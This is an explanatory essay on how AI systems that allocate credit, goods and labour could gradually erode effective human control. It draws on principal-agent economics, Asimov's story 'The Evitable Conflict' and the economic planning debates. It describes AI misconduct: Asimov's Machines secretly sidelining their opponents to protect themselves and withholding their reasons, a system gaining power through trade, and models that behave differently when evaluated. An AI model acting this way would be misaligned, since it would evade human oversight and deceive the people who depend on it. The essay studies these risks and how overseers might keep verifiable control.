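# Gradual loss of human control through AI systems that allocate economic resources

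## Formal authority and effective control over an economy

A gradual loss of human control over an economy is a hypothesised process in which AI systems come to decide who gets goods, credit, contracts, labour and energy, while people keep the formal right to make those decisions. Without any seizure of power, people would stop deciding because they could not check the systems' reasoning or because overruling the systems cost too much. Their right to decide would eventually have little effect on what happened. Writers on the subject treat this as the economic part of gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. The central idea, that people can hold a right without being able to use it, comes from the economics of organisations. It was familiar there long before modern AI, and it can apply to ordinary software too.

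### Two ways to hand over allocation

Allocation means deciding who gets scarce resources and what they use them for. For example, a dairy with 1,000 litres of milk cannot fill all its orders if a school wants 400 litres, a cheese-maker 800 and a café 100. In a market, the dairy might raise its price until the three buyers want no more than it has, or honour whichever contract it signed first. Under rationing, an official might decide that the school gets its milk first. This allocation also depends on others. A bank once decided whether to lend the cheese-maker the money for bigger vats, and a grid operator decides whether the dairy's chillers get electricity during a shortage. An economy consists of a vast number of such decisions, each of which affects later ones.

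AI could take over allocation decisions all at once by acting as a planner, a single body or system that decides for a whole economy or sector where resources go, in place of separate buyers and sellers. Its operators would give it an objective function, which is the quantity it should maximize, such as total output or some measure of welfare. The planner would then compute where goods such as milk should go. This handover would be hard to miss because it would probably involve a law, a starting date and a public dispute.

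Control can also shift to AI systems piecemeal and less noticeably, as organisations adopt them separately. A dairy buys pricing software, a bank scores loan applications with a model, a school lets a system choose its suppliers, and a cheese-maker leaves its ordering to an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, but nobody decides on the combined effect. Some of these uses are old. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, listed credit scoring and the screening of loan and insurance applicants among the sorting mechanisms that often rely on algorithms. The separate systems may also share an underlying model. A single general-purpose model could influence decisions across many organisations and sectors, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the evidence on AI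 risks. If a thousand firms' purchasing systems all ran on one model, that model would be something close to a planner for the economy, although nobody had appointed it to that role.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

Formal authority is the recognised right to make or reverse a decision. Effective control is the power to determine what is actually decided, whoever holds that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard treatment of the difference, calls effective control "real authority". It opens with examples from companies and government. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

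In their model, a principal has formal authority over which project to carry out, and a subordinate looks for projects and proposes one. (Economists call anyone who acts on another's behalf an "agent", but "subordinate" avoids confusion with AI agents.) At the start all the candidate projects look alike, and each party would do badly enough under at least one of them that neither would choose at random. The principal studies the projects and learns what each is worth with probability *E*. The subordinate does the same with probability *e*. If the principal knows what the projects are worth, she chooses her own favourite, whatever the subordinate has proposed. If only the subordinate knows, the principal accepts his proposal. If neither knows, no project is carried out.

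Suppose *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.8. The principal has formal authority over every decision, but she knows enough to decide for herself in only 10% of cases. In 80% of the other cases, the subordinate has a proposal and it goes through, so the subordinate effectively decides 72% of all cases (0.9 × 0.8). In the remaining 18%, there is no project.

The split depends heavily on the two probabilities, which is why the model is worth taking seriously for AI. The bottom row of this table shows the case of a system that nearly always has an answer and a person who seldom has time to work one out.

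| *E* (principal knows) | *e* (subordinate has a proposal) | Principal decides | Proposal stands | Nothing done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 2% | 97% | 1% |

Whether this matters to the principal depends on how far the two want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole measure that with a number, α, above 0 and at most 1. If the principal's favourite project would earn her *B*, the subordinate's favourite earns her α*B* on average. In the simplest version of the model α is just the chance that both have the same favourite. The principal's expected payoff is then

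*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, minus the cost of her own study.

Suppose *B* is 100, *E* is still 0.1, *e* is still 0.8, and α is 0.9. Not counting the effort of studying cases, the principal can expect 10 from the cases she decides herself and 64.8 from those she approves without checking. If she refused everything she had not checked, she would keep only the 10. Her deference is therefore a sensible response to a well-informed subordinate who mostly wants what she wants, rather than a sign of laziness.

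The same formula shows why she would not try very hard to know more, and why she has less reason to examine the proposals as they become better and more agreeable. Going from ignorance to knowledge is worth (1 − *e*α)*B* to her, which is 28 in this example. It would be 84 if α were only 0.2, and 10 if α stayed at 0.9 but the subordinate improved until he always had a proposal.

The model assumes that the principal knows α, which is an awkward assumption for AI. Someone who relies on a system she cannot check has to guess α from experience, and once she has stopped looking, she will be slow to notice if α falls. In the model, a low α corresponds to a misaligned system, one that pursues or produces outcomes other than those the people concerned want.

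Even at α = 0.2, the uninformed principal accepts the proposal because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. As Aghion and Tirole note, this result depends on the assumption that a proposal serving the subordinate's interests never leaves the principal worse off than inaction. Suppose instead that each unwanted proposal loses her 50. At α = 0.9, blind acceptance still earns an average of 85 per proposal, but at 0.2 it loses 20, since in every five proposals one good one brings in 100 and four bad ones lose 200. She should then refuse, or demand evidence that rules out the harmful options. Formal authority therefore keeps some of its force when its holder can refuse proposals that lack such evidence, provided that she can verify the evidence she is shown.

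Two ordinary pressures, overload and urgency, lower *E*. A principal with many subordinates spreads her attention over all of them and learns less about each. In a version of the model where the principal can delay a project to study it, but loses profit by doing so, a shorter horizon makes her investigate less and approve more projects without scrutiny.

Aghion and Tirole also see a benefit in managers rarely overruling employees, because an employee who expects to be overruled stops preparing proposals. This part of the theory applies poorly to software, whose effort doesn't depend on how often it is overruled. A firm that lets a pricing system run unchecked saves staff time but gets no extra effort from the system.

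An AI system can gain effective control more subtly than by having its proposals accepted. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, argues that a system can acquire real authority by choosing which options managers see and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. A purchasing manager who picks freely among three suppliers has still lost control of most of the decision if software discarded the other forty. This makes effective control hard to measure. Counting how often people overrule a system is an obvious start, but Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates who expect a refusal may never make the proposal. A low count could also mean either that the recommendations were good or that people approved them without reading them.

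### Why people cannot check

A system is opaque when people cannot find out or check why it made a decision. Secrecy, complexity and speed can each cause opacity, and they require different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest form of opacity. COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use in sentencing, estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It predicts barely better than untrained volunteers. Although COMPAS is a conventional statistical model and not modern AI, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify its method when ruling on its use, because the method was a trade secret. The court allowed COMPAS as an aid but not as the deciding factor. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats this as a problem that forced disclosure could largely fix. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for such cases, in which the people in power could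 find a justification for the output if they wanted to and only the users cannot see how it was produced.

Burrell distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the nature and scale of machine learning. The last kind is harder to fix. An outsider who cannot read code can hire someone who can, but even an expert with every file for a large learned model may be unable to explain why it rejected a particular loan application.

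The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the importance of complexity as an obstacle is often overstated. In their view, much opacity is deliberate, and firms and agencies excuse it by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will game the system. Their remedy starts with disclosing figures that reveal little about the system, such as error rates and how errors are distributed across groups. If the figures showed a suspicious pattern, the operator would have to explain it and perhaps disclose more. This works even when nobody can follow the model's inner reasoning.

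The proposal seems right, and it would expose a lender whose model wrongly rejects one group twice as often as another, but it helps less with overruling a system case by case. A loan officer who knows that a system has a 5% error rate still does not know which of a hundred files it got wrong. Rost adds that recent models can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so test figures for the most capable systems may not describe ordinary use. Rost also hypothesises that disclosure becomes less effective as systems become more capable than their overseers, based on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements for governing AI.

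When decisions are made quickly, people cannot consider each one before it takes effect, even if the rule is public and simple. If a price changes every few minutes, an explanation that takes an hour to read arrives too late to be useful. People can still set limits in advance or inspect a sample afterwards. Cost is also part of the difficulty. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time. Past some point in this model, each firm does better for itself by using systems that nobody has verified. The paper warns that using a second AI to do the verifying creates false confidence when both systems share the same blind spots.

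### What stands in the way of an override

An override is a human decision that rejects, changes or reverses what a system has decided or recommended. Sometimes people can't override a system because they have no legal right to do so. The school in the milk example may have signed a contract that binds it to the system's choice of supplier, and the cheese-maker has no say over the bank's scoring model. Legislators can grant this right, as European law does for some automated decisions.

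A formal right gives people little control if they do not know when to use it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and routine approval without real scrutiny provides little protection. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar test for research teams and adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and AI perform together. A legal right to an explanation may therefore do little to improve people's judgement.

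Competence can also decay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a later edition of the expert survey, cites a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI support. This is one study in one speciality, but it suggests that deferring to AI now lowers *E* later, an effect the static model leaves out.

The cost of reversing a decision can also stop a person who has the right to overrule a system and knows that it is wrong. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead without asking and the principal can stop the project later at a cost. Suppose that reversing a decision costs 50. If the better choice would have earned 30 more, the principal lets the mistake stand. If it would have earned 80 more, she steps in. If the cost of reversal rises to 90, she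 lets both mistakes stand, although her rights and knowledge are unchanged.

Overriding a system that allocates economic resources tends to become harder the longer it is used, because other people build on its decisions. The cheese-maker hires staff based on its milk allocation, and people from the old purchasing department find other jobs. Much smaller obstacles can also discourage people from intervening. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the 2026 report, people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from running a bank, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

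The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead says that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response plan on the difference between extremely costly and impossible. This is the most important distinction for an economy, because a society that could switch off its allocation systems only by accepting months of shortages would still have the formal authority to do so.

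### Slow and sudden takeover, and who gains

In the better-known scenarios of AI takeover, a system acts against its overseers by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. The 2025 report calls this "active" loss of control. In the "passive" kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are "too opaque, complex, or fast" for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing them because they trust the results. Competition adds pressure to delegate, because a firm that checks everything may fall behind one that does not. The report notes that the passive kind has been studied particularly little, and its successor mostly leaves it out.

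Defences against a sudden takeover can target its decisive moment. A gradual takeover happens through a long series of small delegations, most of them easy to undo when they are made, and no single one would obviously justify stopping.

An AI system could also actively pursue a gradual takeover. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that a system with goals of its own might prefer trade to force, because force invites retaliation. It could grow rich and employ people. Bales concedes that this makes it harder to argue that humans would be disempowered, since people may benefit from the trade. But even if people prosper, humanity could lose its influence over where civilisation goes. Bales calls this disenfranchisement and distinguishes it from incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good lives.

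Bales treats separately the possibility that some people use AI to take power from everyone else. People subject to an AI system's decisions can easily confuse this with a loss of human control to AI. Suppose the cheese-maker's loan application fails. If the bank's directors can find out why, change the scoring model's objective function and replace the model next month, they have effective control and the AI is their instrument. But if the directors cannot explain the refusal either, and cannot go back to human loan officers because rival banks answer in seconds, they have lost effective control too, even though they own the software and collect the profits. This can happen even if the software does not seek power.

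Owners may also have reason to obscure how much control they have. Cofone and Strandburg argue that claims about secrecy can shield choices that benefit the decision-maker and harm the public, and it is convenient for a bank to be able to say "the computer refused you." The cheese-maker cannot tell from the letter whether the bank's directors control the lending decisions or are also guessing at the model's reasons. If the directors are in control, a disclosure order or a change of ownership could help. If they are guessing, new directors would inherit the same model and face the same competitors.

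## Asimov's Machines: a planner nobody can check

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict", the whole world is in the position of those bank directors. *Astounding Science Fiction* published the story in June 1950, and it closes his collection *I, Robot*. It is set in 2052, when four computers called the Machines run the world economy. Officials keep their titles, and nobody has seized power. The story is an early and unusually full account of how a planner could gain effective control, and most of it consists of people arguing over evidence.

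### Advice that everyone follows

The Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern Regions have 3.3 billion people in total, and each Region has its own Machine. Each Machine uses data about its Region to work out such things as where factories should go and how much labour a canal needs. It also relies on the other three Machines' results, so an error in one would spread to all of them. Unemployment, shortages and famine have disappeared. Ownership hardly matters, because owners can use their factories only as the Machines direct.

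The Machines' instructions are formally only advice, and nothing forces the owners to comply. Executives follow them because disobedience gives worse results. Ching Hso-lin, the official responsible for the Eastern Region's 1.7 billion people, cheerfully calls his job a sinecure. His counterpart in the Tropics, Lincoln Ngoma, thinks his Region could manage without its Machine, though perhaps more slowly and less well. Doing without one would be harder in the East, where the yeast industry feeds most people and has grown twentyfold in a decade under the Machine.

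Nobody can check the Machines' working, because people designed only their distant ancestor. A team of mathematicians spent several years calculating the design of an artificial brain. They used that brain to design a more complicated one, used the second to design a third, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. Vincent Silver, research director at the company that makes them, admits that no human could examine them for faults. Asimov's Machines only collect and analyse data and are not all-round geniuses, but they work on a scale and at a speed that no person can follow.

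People trust them anyway because of the First Law of Robotics, a rule built into every robot in Asimov's stories. It forbids robots from injuring a human being or, by doing nothing, letting one come to harm.

### Who is making the errors?

The first problems are small. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, no more than a few days of world demand. The Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain are producing too little, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government as World Co-ordinator, worries because the Machines should not make even small mistakes.

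Byerley reasons by elimination. Silver assures him that the Machines correct themselves and cannot be faulty. Hiram Mackenzie, who runs the Northern Region, says nobody can feed them false data, because a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. That leaves the possibility that people are disobeying the Machines. Byerley suspects the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful industrialists who resent taking orders from a computer. Five directors of World Steel belong to it, as do the engineer in charge of the canal and at least one of the men behind the mercury mines. Byerley decides to outlaw the Society and make every executive swear that he is not a member.

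The first step is the weak one. Silver vouches for the Machines but also says that no human can check them, so his assurance rests on theory alone. Rising waste in the East is also evidence against it. Ching tells Byerley that waste there is just under a tenth of one percent of output. Byerley replies that it was nearer a thousandth of one percent in the Machine's first years, and Ching attributes the rise to the growing complexity of production. Those figures would fit a planner that is simply getting worse at a harder job. Byerley drops that explanation because the only available expert tells him to.

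### Calvin's argument

Byerley consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, who first argues that disobeying the Machines achieves nothing. Whenever an executive departs from an instruction, the Machine uses the size and direction of the departure as data for the next problem and adjusts its next instruction to compensate. Suppose the best output for a steelworks is 100,000 tons and its director always makes 10% more than he is told. The Machine sets his target at about 90,900 tons, and he produces 100,000, believing he has defied it.

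The steelworks example undermines a common measure of human control, the number of times people override a system. The director overrides the Machine every time but still controls nothing, because the Machine predicts his overrides and corrects for them. A high count can therefore be as misleading as a low one. The Machine's method depends on the director being predictable. If he tossed a coin before each decision, the Machine could correct for him only on average.

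Calvin concludes that the apparent errors are deliberate, since disobedience cannot cause errors and the Machines do not make them. Byerley had suspected members of the Society because they were close to every failure, but Calvin points out that they all ended up worse off and infers that they were the targets.

She thinks the Machines' motive comes from the First Law. Because they work for everyone, the rule for them becomes that they may not harm humanity or let it come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause of it. They must therefore protect themselves, which gives them a reason to remove their opponents from positions of influence, even though the rule concerns only human welfare.

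The same rule keeps the harm small, because a Machine may hurt someone only as much as it must to protect a greater number. Rama Vrasayana, a member of the Society who ran an iodine plant, went out of business when a more efficient plant opened in the same city. The Machine had allowed the new plant and failed to warn him to modernise or merge. He now works there as an engineer, with less pay and less responsibility. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, resigned after a cave-in. His superiors reran the calculation, got an answer that allowed for heavy rain, and blamed him. He insisted that he had followed the Machine's figures and that its first answer had been different, which is true if Calvin is right.

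The last part of Calvin's theory is that the Machines keep their reasons secret. Byerley had given a Machine the data on the steel decision and asked it to explain the surplus. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that an explanation exists and the Machine will not give it. She reasons that learning they no longer run their own affairs would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which the First Law forbids. People might also resist changes that were good for them. A court can order a company to disclose a secret method, but here the planner itself withholds the reason, and the officials who might demand it depend on the planner.

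Calvin admits that she is guessing. The Society's members would be linked to the damage whether they were committing sabotage or the Machines were targeting them, and a theory in which the evidence is deliberately hidden is hard to refute. She makes one testable prediction, that Byerley's crackdown will constantly run into trouble, but the story ends before he tries it. Asimov clearly wants readers to believe her. Byerley cannot tell whether the planner is faulty, sabotaged or steering him, and each would call for a different response.

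### Did people ever control the economy?

Byerley protests that humanity has then lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because its future had always depended on economic and social forces that nobody understood, on the climate and on the outcomes of wars. She says the Machines understand those forces and suggests that the result may be wonderful.

She overstates the history. People have often changed parts of the economy on purpose, for example by shortening the working day by law or rationing food in wartime, though nobody ever controlled the whole of it. Her comparison of the Machines to impersonal forces also fails by her own account of them. A farmer who digs a well against drought gets water, because the weather does not adapt to wells. The Machines treat every act of resistance as data and cancel it. Learning more about an impersonal force helps people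 protect themselves from it, but learning about the Machines does not help Byerley, because they have already allowed for what he will do.

Markets fall somewhere in between. An economy can also frustrate a policy: if a government caps the price of bread, bakers may switch to cake. But each baker is trying to earn a living, not to keep the government from ever succeeding, so the government can pay them to keep baking bread.

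Calvin's case is stronger on welfare. Nothing limits the harm a drought does, while the Machines do as little harm as they can. People could reasonably prefer a well-meaning planner to bad luck if they knew what it was aiming for, but Calvin does not know. She says the Machines might be leading humanity towards a farming society, a world of cities, a caste system or anarchy, whichever is really best for it. The people in the story are prosperous and have no influence over where they are going, a condition Bales calls disenfranchisement.

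An essay from AIER, the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, objects that Asimov skipped the problem of programming the Machines. Someone would have to settle whether every life counts equally, or whether suburbs waste resources, and such questions have no objectively correct answer. The essay also expects politicians to keep tampering with the program. A steel industry that was losing to imports would lobby for a planner that favoured domestic steel. (Its main objection, that a planner could never get the data it needs, belongs to a much older debate about whether planning by computer is feasible.)

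Tampering would make the plan worse, but it would also be a sign that people were still in charge, because officials who can rewrite a planner's objective function have effective control, however badly they use it. Byerley can no longer do this, because nobody understands the Machines well enough to alter them. The essay adds that machines beyond human control might have interests of their own. Asimov rules this out with a law that no robot can break, but no developer today knows how to build such a law into an AI system.

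In *Fantastyka i futurologia*, his study of science fiction, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem praised the story's central theme as valuable both empirically and for thinking about the future. The praise seems fair if it applies to the story's institutions, because the official with nothing to decide and the engineer whom nobody believes are plausible even without robots.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

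Ten years after Asimov's story, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener reached a similar conclusion about real machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), he argued that people could lose control of a machine merely because they are slow. A driver who reacts too late hits the wall, even though the brakes work and he has every right to use them. People may eventually be able to understand any machine, but their criticism is useless if it comes after the machine has finished. Wiener added that automatic programming leaves designers and operators without a real understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions, so they may lack the information to know when to switch it off.

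Wiener's economic example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has the wrong objective function, and nobody is watching it. Speed is not the main problem, since the owner had six months to check the warehouse. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, lists Wiener among the first computer scientists to warn of such risks and credits him with this point about purpose.

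Wiener's evidence that machines could outgrow their makers was a checkers program developed at IBM, which learned to beat its own programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a report for *Fortune* magazine, gives Samuel's explanation of his defeats. He said the program used no knowledge that a person could not have, and won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

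That explanation includes the premise Wiener needed, since he had said that machines could escape control simply by working faster than people, without being more intelligent. The bottle factory example doesn't depend on a machine with a will either. The machine does exactly what its programmer intended, and the owner is still ruined. Samuel could be right about where a machine's intentions come from without having answered either point.

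### How the two positions look now

Wiener's argument about speed applies to ordinary software as well as to AI, and both now do much more of the economy's work than in 1960. Deseret News, retelling Asimov's story in March 2026, noted that AI screens job applicants, manages supply chains and sets grocery prices. The warning applies more strongly to some uses than to others, because Wiener was concerned with actions that are both fast and irrevocable. A shop can correct a bad price within the hour, but if a bank wrongly refuses a loan and the firm goes bankrupt, correcting the error will not restore the firm.

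Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint from a project that collects past scares about technology, observes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called his fears "largely unjustified". Those verdicts are fair for the computers of the time, which people mostly still had time to correct, but they are little evidence about systems that work faster and do more.

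Samuel's account of how machines work has held up less well. He held that a machine can do nothing until someone has shown it how, so its makers must always understand more than it does. According to Burck, he allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. The nearest thing to it then was the Perceptron, a device that learned to recognise letters by strengthening its connections after each success. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, as the Perceptron was. Their developers choose the data and the training goal, but training sets billions of connection strengths that nobody can fully interpret. The developers did not need the superior understanding that Samuel thought would keep people in control.

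Asimov was more convincing about responsibility. In 1981 he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". People still choose what a lending model should maximise and whether to rely on it, and a bank that blames its computer for a refused loan is hiding those choices.

Burck offered a different reassurance, that competition would protect human judgement, because a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. That was sensible in 1964, when a machine's judgement on most business questions was poor. Once the machine's advice is usually better or cheaper than a manager's, a company that stops to check it is at a competitive disadvantage. Asimov's executives already face this problem, since they are free to ignore the Machines but lose money when they do.

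## Whether a computer can plan an economy

The free-market essay on Asimov's story objected that the Machines could never get the data they needed. Economists had been arguing about that since 1920, thirty years before the story appeared, in the socialist calculation debate. They initially asked, without computers in mind, whether a state that owned all the factories could use them sensibly. The answer depended on what a planner would have to know.

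### Prices and equations

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people under socialism could still trade consumer goods, so cigars, for example, would come to have a price in cigarettes. But the state would own every machine and mine, and nobody would ever buy or sell one, so these production goods would have no prices. Mises argued that a planner could decide it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but could not work out the cheapest way to make either, because it would have no common unit for adding up the materials and equipment each method used. It would face the same problem in choosing between a river and a bigger coal mine as a source of power. A farmer living alone can weigh simple choices in his head, but a planner would have to calculate to coordinate thousands of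 factories that supply one another.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in 1936 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for every input. Managers of state firms would have to choose the cheapest method at those prices and expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. If firms wanted more steel than was available, the board would raise its price, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it.

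The scheme relies on managers following the rule honestly. Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian, asked what would motivate them to do so and what would stop them cheating. As Jacek Kochanowicz explains in his introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek expected the board to need a large staff of controllers to compare each manager's choice with all the options he had turned down.

### Knowledge that statistics leave out

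Hayek's more famous objection is that no single mind ever has all the data that planning needs. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that economists who treated planning as a set of equations had assumed away the hard part, which is getting the figures for every resource, production method and want. Much of what matters is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, or a ship about to sail half empty. Statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be crucial to a particular decision. Hayek concluded that such decisions had to stay with the "man on the spot".

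That man also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and he can learn enough from prices. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing which happened.

Later writers often call part of this local knowledge tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot put it into words. For example, a baker may know by touch when dough is ready. Tacit knowledge is a harder problem for a planner than knowledge that is merely dispersed, because a planner could ask people for facts they can state.

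Lange returned to the dispute in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He wrote that if he were rewriting his old essay, he would answer Hayek with "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a pre-electronic computing device that reached its answer slowly and through business cycles, if at all. But he granted that some problems might be too big for any computer, and that the market would still have to confirm forecasts of what consumers wanted.

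This is a good answer to the 1930s objection that nobody could solve so many equations, but it misses Hayek's 1945 argument, because a computer that solves the equations in a second still needs someone to supply the numbers. Lange was also optimistic about the arithmetic. The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joked that even with computers, planners would need 30,000 years to draw up a fully detailed plan for one year. Yuri Maltsev, a Soviet economist who became a fierce critic of planning, tells the joke in his foreword to Mises's essay.

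### Chile's Cybersyn and the Soviet OGAS

Two socialist governments considered managing their economies by computer, and neither got close to what Lange described.

By the end of 1971, Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, had brought all the major mining firms and 68 of the most important industries under state control, and his officials were struggling to manage them. They hired Stafford Beer, a British expert on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The historian Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how Beer's team linked factories by telex to the one mainframe computer it could use, starting with 400 telex machines that an earlier government had bought and left in storage. Conventional statistical software, not AI, forecast production figures and flagged unusual ones so that officials could concentrate on the factories in trouble.

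Cybersyn was designed for people to make the decisions, in an operations room. It had no objective function and was never meant to be a planner in Lange's sense. Beer also wanted workers to use the room and to design the models of their own factories. He reasoned that nobody knew a plant better than the man who spent his life in it, which is similar to Hayek's argument about local knowledge.

The telex network was the simplest part of the system and the most useful. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972 to bring the economy to a halt, the government used the network to find trucks and open roads and to send fuel where it was most needed. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. The network helped the government survive the strike, but it could do nothing about inflation or the loss of foreign credit. The full system "was never completely implemented", as Medina (2011)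 writes in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, and the military coup of September 1973 ended it.

The Soviet proposal, OGAS, was far larger. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed it in 1962 as a three-tier national network for managing the economy, with a computer centre in Moscow. An earlier plan by Anatoly Kitov had failed in 1959 because, according to Wikipedia, the military feared having to share information with civilian planners. By 1970 Glushkov had promises of support from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, according to New East Digital Archive, but the Politburo refused him the money on 1 October that year. The P2P Foundation's *OGAS* blames bureaucratic infighting, particularly by the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, who saw the network as a threat to his ministry. The historian Benjamin Peters likewise blames competition among self-interested institutions. The ministries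 kept their power to make decisions, and a party congress in 1971 approved only an expansion of local information systems.

Neither case tests Hayek's argument, because Chile's system never allocated anything and the Soviet one, OGAS, was never built. OGAS is better evidence about politics, since the officials who would have lost power to a national system could see the threat and were able to stop it.

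### A plan that anyone can check

In 1939, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich came up with a better approach to planning than either network. He worked out how to find the best production plan when the objective and all the limits are simple sums, a method now called linear programming. He later won a Nobel Prize for work on the subject.

Suppose a factory can make two goods from a limited supply of machine time and steel.

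| | Good A | Good B | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price | 30 | 20 | |
| Machine-hours per unit | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Steel per unit | 1 | 1 | 80 |

The objective function is the total value of sales, 30*A* + 20*B*. If the factory makes only A, it runs out of machine time after 50 units, which are worth 1,500, and has 30 units of steel left over. If it makes only B, it runs out of steel after 80 units, which are worth 1,600, and the machines are idle for 20 hours. The best plan is 20 units of A and 60 of B, which uses all 100 hours and all 80 units of steel and is worth 1,800.

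The factory's owner could try every mix to be sure that no other is better, but that would be hopeless for an economy. Kantorovich's method also gives each resource a shadow price, which is how much one more unit of it would add to the value of the best plan. Here both shadow prices are 10. With one more machine-hour the factory could make 21 of A and 59 of B, worth 1,810. With one more unit of steel it could make 19 of A and 62 of B, also worth 1,810.

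The shadow prices prove that the plan is the best one. At 10 each, the two machine-hours and one unit of steel in a unit of A cost 30, exactly its sale price, and the resources in a unit of B cost 20, exactly its sale price. Whatever the factory makes is therefore worth the same as the resources it uses up. All its resources together are worth 100 × 10 + 80 × 10 = 1,800, so no plan can earn more than that:

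30*A* + 20*B* = 10(2*A* + *B*) + 10(*A* + *B*) ≤ 10 × 100 + 10 × 80 = 1,800.

This answers Mises on a narrow point, because steel and machine time now have values in a common unit even though nobody has bought or sold either. Some electricity markets, including the one in Texas, set prices in much the same way. Hayek accepted the logic in 1945, when he wrote that even a single mind with all the data would have to attach a numerical value to each scarce resource, and he denied only that any mind could have the data.

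The proof that a plan is optimal matters more for human control than the plan itself. An auditor who has the data, the plan and the shadow prices can confirm that the plan is optimal using only multiplication and addition. This is much easier than finding the best plan for a million goods, and it works even if the planner is dishonest or nobody understands how it reached its answer. Byerley, in Asimov's story, had to take an expert's word that the Machines were sound. An official with access to this kind of proof could refuse any plan that came without one, and so keep some effective control.

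The proof holds only if the data are correct. If the storeroom actually holds only 70 units of steel, the factory cannot carry out the plan, and the best it can do is 30 of A and 40 of B, worth 1,700. The auditor's sums for the 80-unit plan would still be correct, so they would not reveal the shortage. The objective can also be wrong. If B is a medicine that sells for 20 because the patients are poor, but society would value it at 40, the factory should make 80 of B and no A. The auditor therefore has to count the steel, and someone has to argue about what the medicine is worth. People can do both, but doing them for an entire economy would take a great deal of work.

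Linear programming also doesn't fit problems where production gets cheaper with scale, or where a planner must build a whole power station or none. In these cases, the shadow prices may put an upper limit on what any plan could earn without showing that the proposed plan reaches it.

A plan from a neural network comes with no such proof. If somebody has written down the limits and the objective, an auditor can test the network's plan against them, and correct shadow prices would be equally good proof even if a network had guessed them. But people often use neural networks because they cannot write the problem down. A bank has no formula for whether a borrower will repay, so it trains a model on past loans. An auditor can compare the model's decisions with later results, but cannot prove that a particular decision was the best one.

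### What AI changes

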